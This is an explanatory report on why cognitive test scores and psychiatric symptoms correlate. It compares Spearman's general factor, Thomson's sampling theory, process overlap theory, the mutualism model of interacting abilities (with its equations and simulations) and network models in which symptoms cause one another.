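# Mutualism and network models: explaining correlated measures without a common latent cause

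## Why measures correlate: three kinds of explanation

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and people with one symptom of depression tend to have several. Psychologists have usually attributed each pattern to a hidden common cause, general intelligence for the tests and depression for the symptoms. Mutualism and network models can explain these correlations without one, because abilities strengthen one another as a child grows (mutualism) or one symptom brings on the next (networks). In sampling theory, an older alternative, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same mental processes.

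### Spearman's finding

The dispute goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) tested how finely 24 village children could tell apart tones, shades and weights, and compared the results with three ratings of each child's cleverness. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. At 0 the two measures have no linear relationship, and at 1 they rise and fall in exact step. All nine correlations between the tests and the ratings were positive, averaging .38, and the lowest was .25. For pupils at a preparatory school, Spearman had examination results in four subjects and measures of pitch discrimination and musical talent. These also all correlated positively with each other, and the lowest correlation was .40, between musical talent and pitch discrimination.

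Scores on all cognitive tests correlate positively with one another, a finding psychologists now call the positive manifold. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) notes that it appears whatever the task and in many populations. The correlations vary in strength, though. Vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mentally rotating shapes, and *What Is IQ?* (Kovacs and Conway, 2019) reports that correlations between tests are lower among people of higher ability.

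Spearman noticed that the correlations were roughly proportional as well as positive. Pitch discrimination correlated .66 with classics and .54 with English, a ratio of 1.22. Musical talent correlated .63 and .51 with the same two subjects, a ratio of 1.24. The ratios for French and mathematics match less well (1.44 for pitch, 1.12 for music). He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw, in different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". A single function and a group of functions would be quite different findings, and Spearman left the nature of the function for later work.

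### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea became the simplest form of factor analysis. Each test score is a sum:

score = loading × g + unique part

Here g is the general factor, a latent variable, which means that researchers infer it from the pattern among the scores rather than observe it. Scores and g are standardized to a variance of 1, and the unique parts are uncorrelated with g and with one another. A test's loading is therefore its correlation with g, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that g accounts for. Two tests have only g in common, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of .7 correlate at .7 × .7 = .49. The model also implies the near-constant ratios in Spearman's data, because any other test's correlations with classics and English have the same ratio as those two subjects' loadings.

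What happens to the .49 among people who all have the same g? The tool for such questions is the partial correlation, the correlation left between two variables once others are held constant. If X and Y correlate at *a*, and they correlate with a third variable Z at *b* and *c*, the partial correlation is

(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

With g as the third variable, the numerator of the partial correlation is .49 − .7 × .7 = 0. In the one-factor model, people with equal g still differ on each test, but their differences on one test are uncorrelated with their differences on another.

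In practice, researchers can hold other tests constant but not g itself. Holding constant a third test that also loads .7 on g lowers the correlation from .49 to about .33, and each further test lowers it slightly more. A common cause therefore leaves many small partial correlations among the observed scores.

A partial correlation of zero does not show which variable causes which. Spearman used an early version of partial correlation on the village children. Sex and sensory discrimination correlated at .26, but they also correlated with rated intelligence, at .59 and .54 respectively. With intelligence held constant, the .26 fell to −.07 (the modern formula gives −.09 from his rounded figures). He inferred that the sex difference in discrimination was a by-product of the difference in intelligence. The same numbers would appear if intelligence were a common cause of the other two variables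 or a link in a causal chain between them. Intelligence cannot cause a child's sex, which rules out the first explanation here, but with test scores there is usually no such background knowledge to rule one out.

### g as a summary and g as a cause

Current models put g at the top of a hierarchy, above broad abilities such as verbal and spatial skill. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence tests. As a statistic, g is well established. But any table of all-positive correlations yields a general factor on which every test loads positively. Kovacs and Conway conclude that g in this sense is a sophisticated way of restating the positive manifold. They are right about the mere existence of a general factor, but their conclusion goes slightly too far for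 the one-factor model, which also requires the proportional pattern and can fail to fit.

The stronger claim is that g is something in people that causes their scores. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who defended this claim at length, described g in 1998 as "a source of variance in performance". In statistical terms, this interpretation is reflective, while the interpretation of g as a summary of the scores is formative. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the reflective interpretation with a set of mediocre thermometers. Their readings correlate because temperature drives them all, and a factor analysis recovers the temperature. Its formative example is an economic index, which summarizes how companies are doing but doesn't cause them to prosper.

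Scores on g predict school results, job performance and even longevity, but this doesn't show whether g is a cause or an index, because an index can also predict well. If g is a cause, it makes sense to search for its basis in the brain and the genes, and anything that raised it would raise performance generally. If g is an index, there is nothing to find beyond the abilities that go into it.

The statistician David Bartholomew thought that positive correlations make a prima facie case for a common latent variable. But he wrote in 2004 that although factor analysis shows that the data are what one would expect if g existed, it "leaves open the possibility that some other mechanism could have produced the correlation." Van der Maas and colleagues start from this possibility. To establish g as a cause, one must rule out the other mechanisms.

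### A common cause

In a common-cause model, the observed variables correlate only because one or more latent variables cause them all. This is the factor model interpreted causally, and for intelligence the usual version has a single cause. Spearman proposed that this cause was mental energy. Other candidates include processing speed, working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while working on something else), brain size, and the efficiency or plasticity of neurons. Many of these are related to test scores, but none is generally accepted as the single source of g.

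After a century, researchers still have not agreed on what the common cause is. This is a problem for the theory but hardly refutes it, since a cause can be real long before anyone identifies it. The theory's strength is its simplicity. One quantity and a list of loadings reproduce, at least roughly, a large table of correlations. The case for the theory therefore depends a good deal on whether another explanation can reproduce the table equally well.

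### Overlapping processes

Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, argued from 1916 that test scores could correlate without a single common cause. He supposed that the mind contains a very large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. He declined to say what a bond was; some might be inherited and others learned. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a similar theory.

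Suppose there are 100 bonds, varying independently from person to person, and two tests each use 49 of them, chosen at random. On average the tests share about 24 bonds. If a test score is the sum of the bonds it uses, the expected correlation is 24/49, or .49, the same as for two tests that each have a loading of .7 on a common factor. In general, a test that uses a fraction *p* of the bonds behaves like a test with a loading of √*p*, so the correlations also follow Spearman's proportional pattern. Yet with ten such tests, there is probably no bond that all ten use.

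Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, regards Thomson's bonds model as Spearman's theory in disguise. He argues that a bond that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, and that Thomson was wrong to credit chance with the correlations, because the fractions assumed for each test determine their expected values. His algebra is right, but it also supports Thomson's case against inferring a single cause. If a pool of independent elements and a single quantity imply the same table of correlations, the table cannot show which of them exists. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived the model on these grounds. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring Mental Capacity*, called the two models statistically indistinguishable but stressed that they imply very different accounts of the brain.

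Jensen and Hans Eysenck, another defender of g, raised empirical objections, which van der Maas and colleagues summarize. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Searching a display and searching one's memory seem unrelated but correlate highly. Repeating digits forwards and backwards seem nearly identical but correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, but it should cause a general decline if abilities widely share the same elements.

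In their 2017 paper, van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the facts behind these objections are robust. They add that some sampling seems inevitable, because it appears impossible to build a test that measures only one thing. The objection about brain damage seems to count against randomly scattered bonds, but much less so if some elements serve only language and others only spatial tasks. Conway and colleagues favour sampling themselves, but concede that Thomson's version has little connection to psychology because it leaves the bonds unspecified, and that it does not explain why verbal, spatial and other tests form clusters.

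Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016 to repair both faults. Its elements are psychological processes, some of which are specific to a domain such as language or space. Others are executive processes, which keep attention on the task and shut out distraction, and a great many tests use them. No single process takes part in every item of every test, so there is no general ability. The forward and backward digit tasks are then less puzzling, because reversing the digits puts an extra load on executive processes.

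The theory also replaces Thomson's addition with a bottleneck, in which weakness in one domain limits performance on the whole test item. Its formal version belongs to item response theory, a family of latent-variable models that give the probability of each answer as a function of a person's latent level. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain but not across domains, because the model multiplies the probabilities of meeting each domain's demands. If a puzzle needs attention control and spatial skill, a person with a .5 chance of meeting the attention demand and a .9 chance of meeting the spatial one has a .45 chance of solving it. Raising the spatial figure to .99 would lift that chance only to about .50, while raising the attention figure to .9 would lift it to .81. Weak executive processes, such as attention control, therefore lower scores on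 many kinds of tests at once, whereas when these processes are strong, scores depend more on specific skills. This would explain why tests correlate more strongly among people of lower ability.

In a simulation that Kovacs and Conway cite, a standard factor model with a strong general factor fits data generated without any process common to all tests. This shows that process-overlap theory could be true, but the evidence that it is true is weaker, partly because the original theory, as Conway and colleagues admit, did not specify the processes that make up the executive system. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, looked for these processes in tasks that measure inhibition, switching between tasks and clearing items from working memory. General processing speed in these tasks was moderately related to fluid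 intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Processing speed has long been proposed as a common cause, so this result does little to favour process overlap over g.

### Direct interaction

The remaining possibility is that the abilities affect one another. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn let the child use short-term memory more efficiently. Language likewise helps reasoning, which helps with learning language. The 2006 mutualism model expresses this idea in equations in which cognitive processes support one another's growth. If sampling alone explained the correlations, they would be a side effect of impure tests, and perfectly pure tests would not correlate at all. If abilities interact, however, even pure tests would correlate, because the abilities themselves have become correlated.

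The same choice arises in psychiatry. Insomnia, fatigue and low mood often occur together, and clinicians name depression as their cause, much as psychologists name intelligence as the cause of test scores. Overlap could explain some of the pattern, because questions about tiredness and poor sleep may partly measure the same complaint. But sleeping badly also makes a person tired, and being tired for weeks can lower anyone's mood. Symptom network models use such direct links to explain why the symptoms occur together, without needing an underlying disorder.

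### Evidence that could tell them apart

Correlations from a single occasion can rule out particular versions of each account. For instance, a one-factor model fails if the correlations are far from proportional. But such correlations are much weaker evidence against the accounts in general, since each account can be adjusted. Purer measures would be more revealing, because correlations should shrink as measures become purer if overlap is the source. Repeated measurement also shows the order of events. If vocabulary improves reasoning, children with larger vocabularies than their reasoning scores would suggest should later gain more in reasoning, although a common cause that affects vocabulary sooner could produce a similar pattern.

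Van der Maas and colleagues regard experiments as the ideal demonstration, and the three explanations do differ most in what they predict for experiments. Suppose a course directly improves vocabulary and nothing else. In a pure common-cause model, other scores don't change. In the interaction account, they rise later, most of all for the abilities that vocabulary supports. In the sampling account, scores rise immediately on any test that uses the trained processes and don't change on the rest. But a course that also taught children to concentrate, or that raised g itself, would improve other scores too, so experimenters have to know what the treatment changed before they can count a spreading effect as evidence against a common cause.

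## Simulations of intelligence in which abilities strengthen one another

### From lakes to minds

The mathematics of the 2006 mutualism model comes from ecology, and van der Maas and colleagues introduce the model with an example about lakes. Suppose biologists measure water quality and the number and variety of plants and animals in many lakes, and find that lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on the rest. A factor analysis would then yield a general factor for lakes. The biologists could explain this factor without assuming that healthy lakes contain more of some single ingredient, because they know that species depend on one another and that trouble in one part of a lake spreads. The example is idealized. Van der Maas and colleagues don't expect such uniformly positive correlations in practice, because real lakes also contain a good deal of competition.

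In the model, a mind consists of a number of cognitive processes, each with a level, *x*, that is assumed to be measurable with a test. "Process" here can mean anything from short-term memory to reasoning, because the argument does not depend on a particular list.

A process that grows alone follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that ecologists use for a population with limited food:

dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/K)

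The left side is the current speed of growth. The growth rate *a* sets how steep the curve is, and the resources *K* set the level at which growth stops. With *a* = 6 and *K* = 3, a process at a level of .05 grows at a speed of about .3. The speed peaks at 4.5 when the process is halfway to its limit and falls to zero when the process reaches 3. Van der Maas and colleagues think of *K* mainly as a biological limit, such as the size of the neural system that a process relies on.

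The full equation adds a term for the help that process *i* gets from every other process *j*:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here Mᵢⱼ, an entry in the interaction matrix *M*, is the strength with which process *j* supports process *i*. *A complex network framework to model cognition*, a paper on how connections shape correlations, treats this equation as a modified form of logistic growth, and collecting the terms shows why:

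dxᵢ/dt = (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) · (Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ)

The process still follows an S-shaped path, but its ceiling is now Kᵢ plus the support from the other processes. Since they are also growing, the ceiling keeps rising for a while.

Starting values, growth rates and resources differ from person to person, while *M* is the same for everyone. Despite the model's name, the links need not be mutual. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* points out that they can be few, weak or one-way, and that one ability can affect another through a third. Each process would reach its own *K* alone, so none depends on the others to exist. Ecologists call such a partnership facultative. *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions in a Mutualistic Context* (2025) contrasts it with obligatory partnerships, such as that between figs and fig wasps, in which neither species could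 persist without the other.

### Where growth stops

Growth ends when every process has reached its ceiling, so that xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. In matrix form this is x = K + Mx, and solving for x gives the resting state:

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

*I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The solution does not include the growth rates or the starting values, which affect how a person reaches the resting state but not where it is.

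The inverse matrix is easier to understand as the series *I* + *M* + *M*² + *M*³ + …. The first term represents a process's own resources, the second represents the support it gets directly, the third represents the support that reaches it through one intermediary, and later terms represent support through longer chains. The series has a finite sum only if the largest eigenvalue of *M* is below 1, which means roughly that each round of support adds less than the one before.

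The same matrix determines how the final levels vary together across people. If Ψ is the table of variances and covariances of the resources, then

Cov(x) = (I − M)⁻¹ Ψ [(I − M)⁻¹]ᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Suppose the resources are uncorrelated and no link is harmful. Every term of the series is then zero or positive, so no two processes can correlate negatively, and they correlate positively whenever some process's resources affect both of them, even through a long chain. Van der Maas and colleagues proved that, for links of this kind, the condition for a stable resting state is also the condition for this result. The positive manifold is therefore a general consequence of helpful interaction. The proof does not extend to systems with some harmful links, which the authors studied by simulation.

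### Three simulated populations

Each simulation included 1,000 people, each with 16 processes. The growth rates averaged 6 (standard deviation .5), the resources 3 (.5) and the starting values .05 (.01), all fairly arbitrary choices. The processes grew until their levels stopped changing, and the final levels were then factor-analysed as if they were test scores.

In the baseline population, the resources were uncorrelated and *M* was zero. The correlations between processes were close to zero, and no factor was needed to explain the data. In a second population, designed to match the g account, *M* was still zero but the resources correlated at .5, as they would if one underlying quantity raised them all. Without links, each process stops at its *K*, so, as expected, the final levels also correlated at about .5, and a single factor fit them well.

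The mutualism population again had uncorrelated resources, but every entry of *M* was .05. The final levels correlated at about .5, and a single factor again fit well, with high loadings for every process, even though there was no common cause. A researcher who saw only the final scores could not have told this population from the g population, and in this special case a one-factor model with equal loadings implies exactly the same correlations.

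The result is simple enough to check by hand. Each process has 15 supporters at a strength of .05, so the average resting level is

3 / (1 − 15 × .05) = 3 / .25 = 12

Only 3 of the 12 units come from a process's own resources, and the other 9 come from support (15 × .05 × 12). When all links are equal, the resting state of each process reduces to

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + .2 × the sum of all 16 K's) / 1.05

where .2 is .05/.25. Every process thus reflects its own resources and the same sum. To find the correlation, set the variance of each *K* to 1 and ignore the division by 1.05, which affects all processes alike. Two processes share the sum, which contributes .2² × 16 = .64 to their covariance. The sum also contains the resources of both, which adds .2 twice. The covariance is therefore 1.04. The variance of each process is larger by 1, for its own resources, and the correlation is 1.04/2.04 = .51.

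### How much depends on the strength of the links

The 2006 paper does not report the resting correlations for other link strengths, so the values in the table were calculated for this report from the paper's formula. They all assume 16 processes, uncorrelated resources and equal links, and only the strength of the links varies.

| Entry of M | Sum over 15 links | Average resting level | Correlation |
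|---|---|---|---|
| .03 | .45 | 5.5 | .14 |
| .04 | .60 | 7.5 | .26 |
| .05 | .75 | 12 | .51 |
| .06 | .90 | 30 | .87 |
| .065 | .975 | 120 | .99 |
| 1/15 (.067) or more | 1 or more | none (unbounded growth) | none |

When links are 1/15 or stronger, each round of support is at least as large as the one before, and every process grows without limit. The ecologist Robert May called this an "orgy of mutual benefaction". With links of .05, growth also becomes unbounded once there are 21 processes. If the total support for each process stays at .75 but comes from 99 others instead of 15, the correlation falls from .51 to .13.

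Helpful links make the correlations positive at any strength that allows a resting state. Correlations between .3 and .7, however, require link strengths between about .042 and .055, and nothing in the theory implies that the links fall in this range. The simulation therefore shows that mutualism can produce correlations of a realistic size, but it does not predict that size. The g population did not predict it either, because the authors built in the correlation of .5, but there a small error in the assumed value would have produced an equally small error in the result.

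Unbounded growth seems to be an artifact of this particular equation, in which the support one ability gives another increases in strict proportion to the first ability's level. The equation belongs to the Lotka–Volterra family, which ecologists first used for predators and prey. According to Stucchi et al. (2022), equations of this type are seriously flawed as models of mutualism because positive interactions create spurious feedback. In nature, the strength of an interaction can change as populations grow. The same is plausible for abilities, since the ten-thousandth word a child learns probably helps reasoning less than the thousandth. If support levelled off like this, growth would always stop. Van der Maas and colleagues also cite a proof that a little random noise prevents unbounded growth.

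These repairs leave the harder problem of estimating the size of the links from something other than the correlations they are meant to explain. Studies that follow people over time can help. For example, *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports that people with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and that people with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary.

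### Differences between people without g

The mutualism population has no g, but some people still do better than others at everything because their resources are higher on average. This happens by chance, since each person's 16 resource values come from separate random draws. *M* cannot explain the differences because it is the same for everyone. With equal links, a person's average final level is exactly four times the average of their resources. One extra unit of resources for memory raises memory by 1.14 and each of the other 15 processes by .19, four units in all. When the links are unequal, the average final level is a weighted sum of the resources, in which those of influential processes count for more.

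People can therefore reach the same high general level in different ways. One may have exceptional resources for memory, another for language, and a third may have no outstanding strength but no weakness either. In the g account, people with the same level of g have it because of the same underlying cause.

The weighted sum predicts performance on every test, so a critic could argue that it is g under another name, much as Tredoux does of Thomson's bonds. But the sum is something a researcher computes, and anyone who looked for its basis in the brain would find 16 separate things. Van der Maas and colleagues count the failure to find a single biological basis for g as evidence for alternatives like theirs. This is fair but modest support, since the failure is equally consistent with sampling theory.

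### High loadings and group factors

In the mutualism model, a process can have a high loading either because it strongly influences the others or because they strongly influence it. Van der Maas and colleagues gave the 16 processes different strengths, from .005 to .08. In one simulation these numbers set how strongly each process influenced the others, and in another how strongly the others influenced it. The process with the strength of .08 had the highest loading both times. In the g account, by contrast, the tests with the highest loadings are the best measures of g, so they are the natural ones to study to learn what g is.

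This matters for anyone who hopes to raise intelligence through a single process. Working memory might load highly because it supports the other abilities, or equally because they support it. In the second case, training it would do little for the rest, though only experiments can show what training actually does. Even the right target can be hard to guess in such a system. Biologists sometimes try to clear a murky lake by removing most of the fish, and in some cases this works better than cutting the fertilizer that probably caused the murk.

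Equal links between processes produce a single factor but not the clusters found in real test batteries. To imitate these clusters, another simulation arranged the 16 processes in four groups of four, with links of .08 within a group and .02 between groups. Models with one, two or three factors did not fit the simulated data, but a model with four did. The four factors correlated with one another, and a hierarchical model with a general factor and four group factors also fit well.

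The pattern is right, but the correlations are too weak. The resting-state formula gives correlations of about .25 within a group and .13 between groups, and the first principal component, a rough stand-in for g, accounts for only 20 percent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60 percent. Making every link 50 percent stronger raises the correlations to .54 and .40 and the share of variance to 46 percent. Weakening the links between groups has the opposite effect and leads towards separate intelligences with no general factor. The same equation can therefore accommodate different theories of the structure of ability.

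The links don't need to be this orderly. Random links with an average strength of .05, spread widely enough that about a fifth were harmful, produced roughly the same average correlation. Individual correlations varied more, and describing the data took more factors, but these factors still correlated positively with one another. Many links can also be zero, which is useful to the theory because learning in one domain often does little for distant ones.

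Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill that a person has acquired. An influential theory holds that people build up crystallized intelligence by investing fluid intelligence. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest representing this in the model with one-way links from fluid to crystallized processes, with crystallized resources that depend on the growth of fluid processes, or with slower growth for crystallized processes. Preliminary simulations worked with all three, so the success of any one is not much evidence for it.

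### Development from infancy onward

Unlike a factor model, the mutualism model describes how scores come about, so it can be compared with what psychologists know about children. In 1949, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between test scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18. Scores in later childhood have a correlation of about .40 to .80 with scores at 18. In the model, early scores reflect starting values and growth rates, neither of which affects the final level. Resources and links affect both the final level and the speed of growth towards it, so scores become better predictors as development proceeds.

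The match is real but is little evidence for mutualism itself. The same increase appeared in the g population, because it follows from logistic growth.

The two populations differ more clearly in how the strength of the positive manifold changes with age. Some psychologists believe that correlations between abilities strengthen early in life (integration), and some believe that they weaken later (differentiation). In the simulated g population, the correlations only strengthened. In the mutualism population, they strengthened and then weakened somewhat, without any added mechanism. The proposed explanation is that the correlations peak when the growth rates have lost most of their influence and the resources do not yet have the larger effect.

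It is unclear which of these patterns actually occurs. Reinert reviewed more than 50 studies in 1970 and found examples of integration, differentiation, both in succession, and neither. When John Carroll reanalysed 12 data sets, he almost always found the same number of factors at every age. Van der Maas and colleagues consider it safest to assume a short period of integration followed by a stable g. In their simulation, integration took up most of childhood when the links were set to .05, so they raised the links to .065 to shorten it.

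That repair creates a problem they do not discuss. At .065 the resting correlations are .99, as the table above shows, and every process ends up at about 40 times its resources. Measurement error would lower the correlations between test scores, but tests of ordinary reliability would still correlate far more strongly than in any real battery. With 16 processes, equal links and uncorrelated resources, the model can match the strength of the positive manifold or its assumed timing, but apparently not both. Unequal links might resolve the conflict. In another simulation, the links became more varied with age while their average stayed constant. More factors then emerged over time, and some processes began to decline after the main period of growth, as some abilities do in adults.

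### Heritability and the Jensen effect

Heritability is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for, and twin studies put it between .5 and .8 for intelligence tests. Genes enter the model through the resources:

Kᵢ = cᵢGᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)Eᵢ

*G* stands for genetic influences on a process, *E* for environmental ones, and *c* for the weight of the genetic part. If *G* and *E* are independent and have equal variance, the heritability of *K* is c²/(c² + (1 − c)²), which is .5 when *c* is 1/2 and .8 when *c* is 2/3. General performance can thus be highly heritable even if separate genes affect each process and none affects g as a whole. This is consistent with the finding that no single gene is strongly related to intelligence, but so is a g that depends on very many genes.

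The heritability of intelligence rises during childhood. The model reproduces this increase only if genes act mainly on resources and much less on growth rates, because early scores depend mostly on starting values and growth rates, while later scores depend mostly on resources.

Jensen reported that the tests with the highest loadings on g also tend to be the most heritable, with correlations above .5 between loadings and heritability. Defenders of g take this result, now known as the Jensen effect, as a sign that g has a strong genetic component. The effect is harder to accommodate because mutualism alone does not produce it. Van der Maas and colleagues had to assume that the genetic influences on different processes correlate slightly, at between .01 and .09. They admit that adding such correlations "undermines the idea of the mutualism model", though very small ones are enough.

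Suppose that all links are .05 and that half of the variation in resources is genetic. If the genetic parts correlate at .05 instead of being uncorrelated, the correlation between tests rises from .51 to .60. Without any links it would be only .025. Interaction still produces most of the correlation, but it also amplifies a small common influence into a noticeable one. A model that explains the Jensen effect in this way combines mutualism with a common cause, and mutualism contributes much more.

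### Parsimony and falsifiability

One objection to the model is that it has too many parameters. Sixteen processes have 240 possible links, but 16 tests have only 120 correlations, so researchers could not estimate the links from the correlations alone. A one-factor model needs just 16 loadings. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that their model replaces a rather mysterious latent variable with a definite mechanism, and that researchers can restrict the links in *M*, for instance by setting them all equal or by using experiments to identify which ones exist. They add that if processes do benefit one another, psychologists have to take those relations seriously even if they are inconvenient to model.

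This last point seems the strongest, since leaving out a known cause does not make a model more accurate. Restricting *M* does less to answer the objection for now, because the authors doubt that all links are equal and had no experimental estimates to use instead.

Another objection, from Jensen, is that explanations of the positive manifold are hard to refute. The authors agree, and say this applies to all three rival accounts. They think the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. A strong g factor in infancy, or early infant scores that predict adult intelligence, would also be a problem for the model, they say. Gilles Gignac has since argued from existing test batteries that g is already stable at age three, but van der Maas and Kan dispute this.

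These tests can count against the model, but its assumptions can be adjusted to fit some unfavorable results. Faster growth would allow a strong g at an earlier age, and correlated starting values could make infant scores more predictive. The perfect correlation has also become less decisive since 2006 because the model changed.

### The unified model and the wiring model

In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues presented a unified model they had first proposed in an earlier paper. It is based mainly on mutualism and separates fluid from crystallized abilities. Some abilities, such as working memory, are more central than others, with stronger links to the rest of the network. The model also includes test sampling. A puzzle test such as Raven's Progressive Matrices would load highly on g because it draws on several abilities at once, even if none of them were especially important.

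The network also includes the environment, following an idea of the economist William Dickens. A child who is slightly better at basketball gets more practice and better coaching, improves further, and then attracts more support. Dickens and the intelligence researcher James Flynn had used such multipliers to explain how IQ could be highly heritable and yet rise by about a standard deviation per generation. If small genetic advantages lead people into better environments, a twin study counts much of the environment's effect as genetic. In the unified model, the benefits can also spread from one ability to another. Simulations by Kees-Jan Kan, a co-author of the 2017 paper, showed that the model can also produce a form of the Jensen effect in which crystallized tests such as vocabulary have both higher loadings and higher heritabilities.

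The unified model is more believable than the original, since it would be odd if tests were perfectly pure or all abilities equally important. It is also harder to refute. If working memory is central enough in the model, its correlation with g could be close to one. In 2006, a perfect correlation was considered the best evidence against mutualism. A nearly perfect correlation, the most that real data could show, would now be compatible with mutualism.

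*Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) describes a different successor, the wired intelligence model of 2019. Its units are single facts and procedures, such as "2 + 3 = 5" or counting on one's fingers, which are much smaller than abilities. A person has either mastered each unit or not. Each person has a separate network, in which two units can be connected only if both are mastered or both are unmastered.

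This rule is enough to produce positive correlations. If there are two facts, and a connection is equally likely to be present or absent wherever the rule permits one, there are six equally likely cases. Both facts are mastered in two cases, one with a connection and one without, and both are unmastered in another two, again with and without a connection. In the remaining two, only one of the facts is mastered, so they cannot be connected. The facts are in the same state in four of the six cases, which makes their correlation 1/3. In larger networks, the correlation between two facts equals the probability that a chain of connections joins them, provided that facts are no more likely overall to be mastered than unmastered. If connections are more common within arithmetic or within language than between the two, group factors also appear.

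The model also produces the Matthew effect, a widening gap between people who do well and people who do badly. In simulations, people who started with identical networks diverged by chance alone. Once the networks grew beyond about 100 units, many people had mastered either nearly everything or nearly nothing, a pattern that schools don't see. The model has no mechanism for correcting mistakes, and teaching would presumably prevent much of this split. Savi and colleagues also find the evidence for a widening gap ambiguous, so it is unclear how much there is to explain.

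They call the rule about connections a strict assumption, and the case for the model depends heavily on it. Children often know one fact but not a closely related one, which the model allows only as long as the two remain unconnected. The mathematics also no longer guarantees a positive manifold if units and connections come and go over time, as they must in a child who is learning.

Savi and colleagues regard both mutualism and wired intelligence as static theories because they describe systems in or approaching equilibrium and leave out the mechanisms that would change the network itself. They also concede that neither theory has specified exactly what its nodes and connections are. For mutualism, this is also a practical obstacle, because researchers can't measure how strongly one process supports another until they decide what the processes are.

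## Simulations of mental disorder as symptoms that cause one another

According to the network theory of mental disorders, symptoms cause one another, and a person has a disorder when the symptoms keep one another going. The theory's components are the symptoms that diagnostic manuals already list for each disorder, so it avoids mutualism's problem of deciding what the interacting processes are.

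### Symptoms without a disease behind them

A lung tumour can cause chest pain, shortness of breath and a bloody cough, and destroying the tumour relieves all three. In *A network theory of mental disorders*, Borsboom (2017) contrasts this with mental disorders. Researchers have found no such common cause for nearly all of them, and Borsboom suspects that none exists. Symptoms can instead cause one another. Someone who believes that other people can read his mind, for instance, becomes suspicious and avoids company. He then meets nobody who might correct the belief, and it grows stronger.

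Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues (2010), in *Comorbidity*, had earlier argued that a strict common-cause model of depression is implausible. Under that model, among equally depressed people, those who slept worse would be no more tired. The standard models also leave no room for feedback loops, such as when fear of panic attacks helps bring on the next one. These are good reasons to reject the strict model, but they don't establish that direct links between symptoms produce most of the correlation. Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians can believe in both an underlying disorder and direct links.

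For Borsboom, one symptom causes another if an intervention that changed the first would change the probability of the second. The link may be biological, as when insomnia causes fatigue, or social, as when heroin use leads to trouble with the police. He calls influences from outside the network of symptoms the external field. These include events such as the death of a partner, but also processes inside the person's body, such as inflammation.

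An episode begins when an outside event activates one or more symptoms, which then activate others. If the links are weak, the symptoms fade once the event has passed. Borsboom's example is normal grief, which can look exactly like major depression while it lasts. If the links are strong, the symptoms keep activating one another and the person stays ill. Scheffer, Bockting and Borsboom (2024), in *A Dynamical Systems View of Psychiatric Disorders*, likewise describe disorders as alternative stable states in which a person can become trapped. Borsboom points out that post-traumatic stress outlasts the trauma and that depression can long outlast a bereavement. Both facts fit the theory, but a trauma might equally leave a lasting change in some common cause.

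The theory best suits disorders with a fairly clear onset. Borsboom is less sure that it fits autism and personality disorders, which develop slowly. He leaves open what the links between symptoms consist of, so other researchers can apply the theory widely. *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to symptom-like features in AI systems.

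### Bridge symptoms

About 45 percent of people who meet the criteria for one mental disorder also receive another diagnosis, which psychiatrists call comorbidity. If each disorder is a common cause of its own symptoms, comorbidity means that the two causes are related, or that a "super disorder" causes both. The network theory can explain comorbidity without either assumption, because symptoms of one disorder can cause symptoms of another. Insomnia that begins with post-traumatic stress can lead to fatigue and poor concentration, which are also symptoms of depression and generalized anxiety and can cause further symptoms of those disorders. Cramer and colleagues call symptoms shared by two disorders bridge symptoms. A chain of causes can also cross between disorders without a shared symptom. In an example from *A Network Perspective on the Comorbidity of Personality Disorders and Mental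 Disorders*, a person has a panic attack in public, worries about having another, avoids public places and finally stops leaving home, so panic disorder has led to agoraphobia.

Cramer and colleagues tested the idea on symptoms of depression and generalized anxiety from a large American survey. In their bridge model, the symptoms of each disorder interact in pairs, and the two disorders connect only through the symptoms they share. They compared models using the Akaike criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes complexity. The bridge model beat a model with independent symptoms by 178 points and a model with three-way interactions by 347 points. But almost any theory of depression predicts that its symptoms correlate, so beating the independence model is weak evidence for the bridge model, and the comparison included no common-cause model. Cramer and colleagues concluded only that their hypothesis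 was "not a priori wrong".

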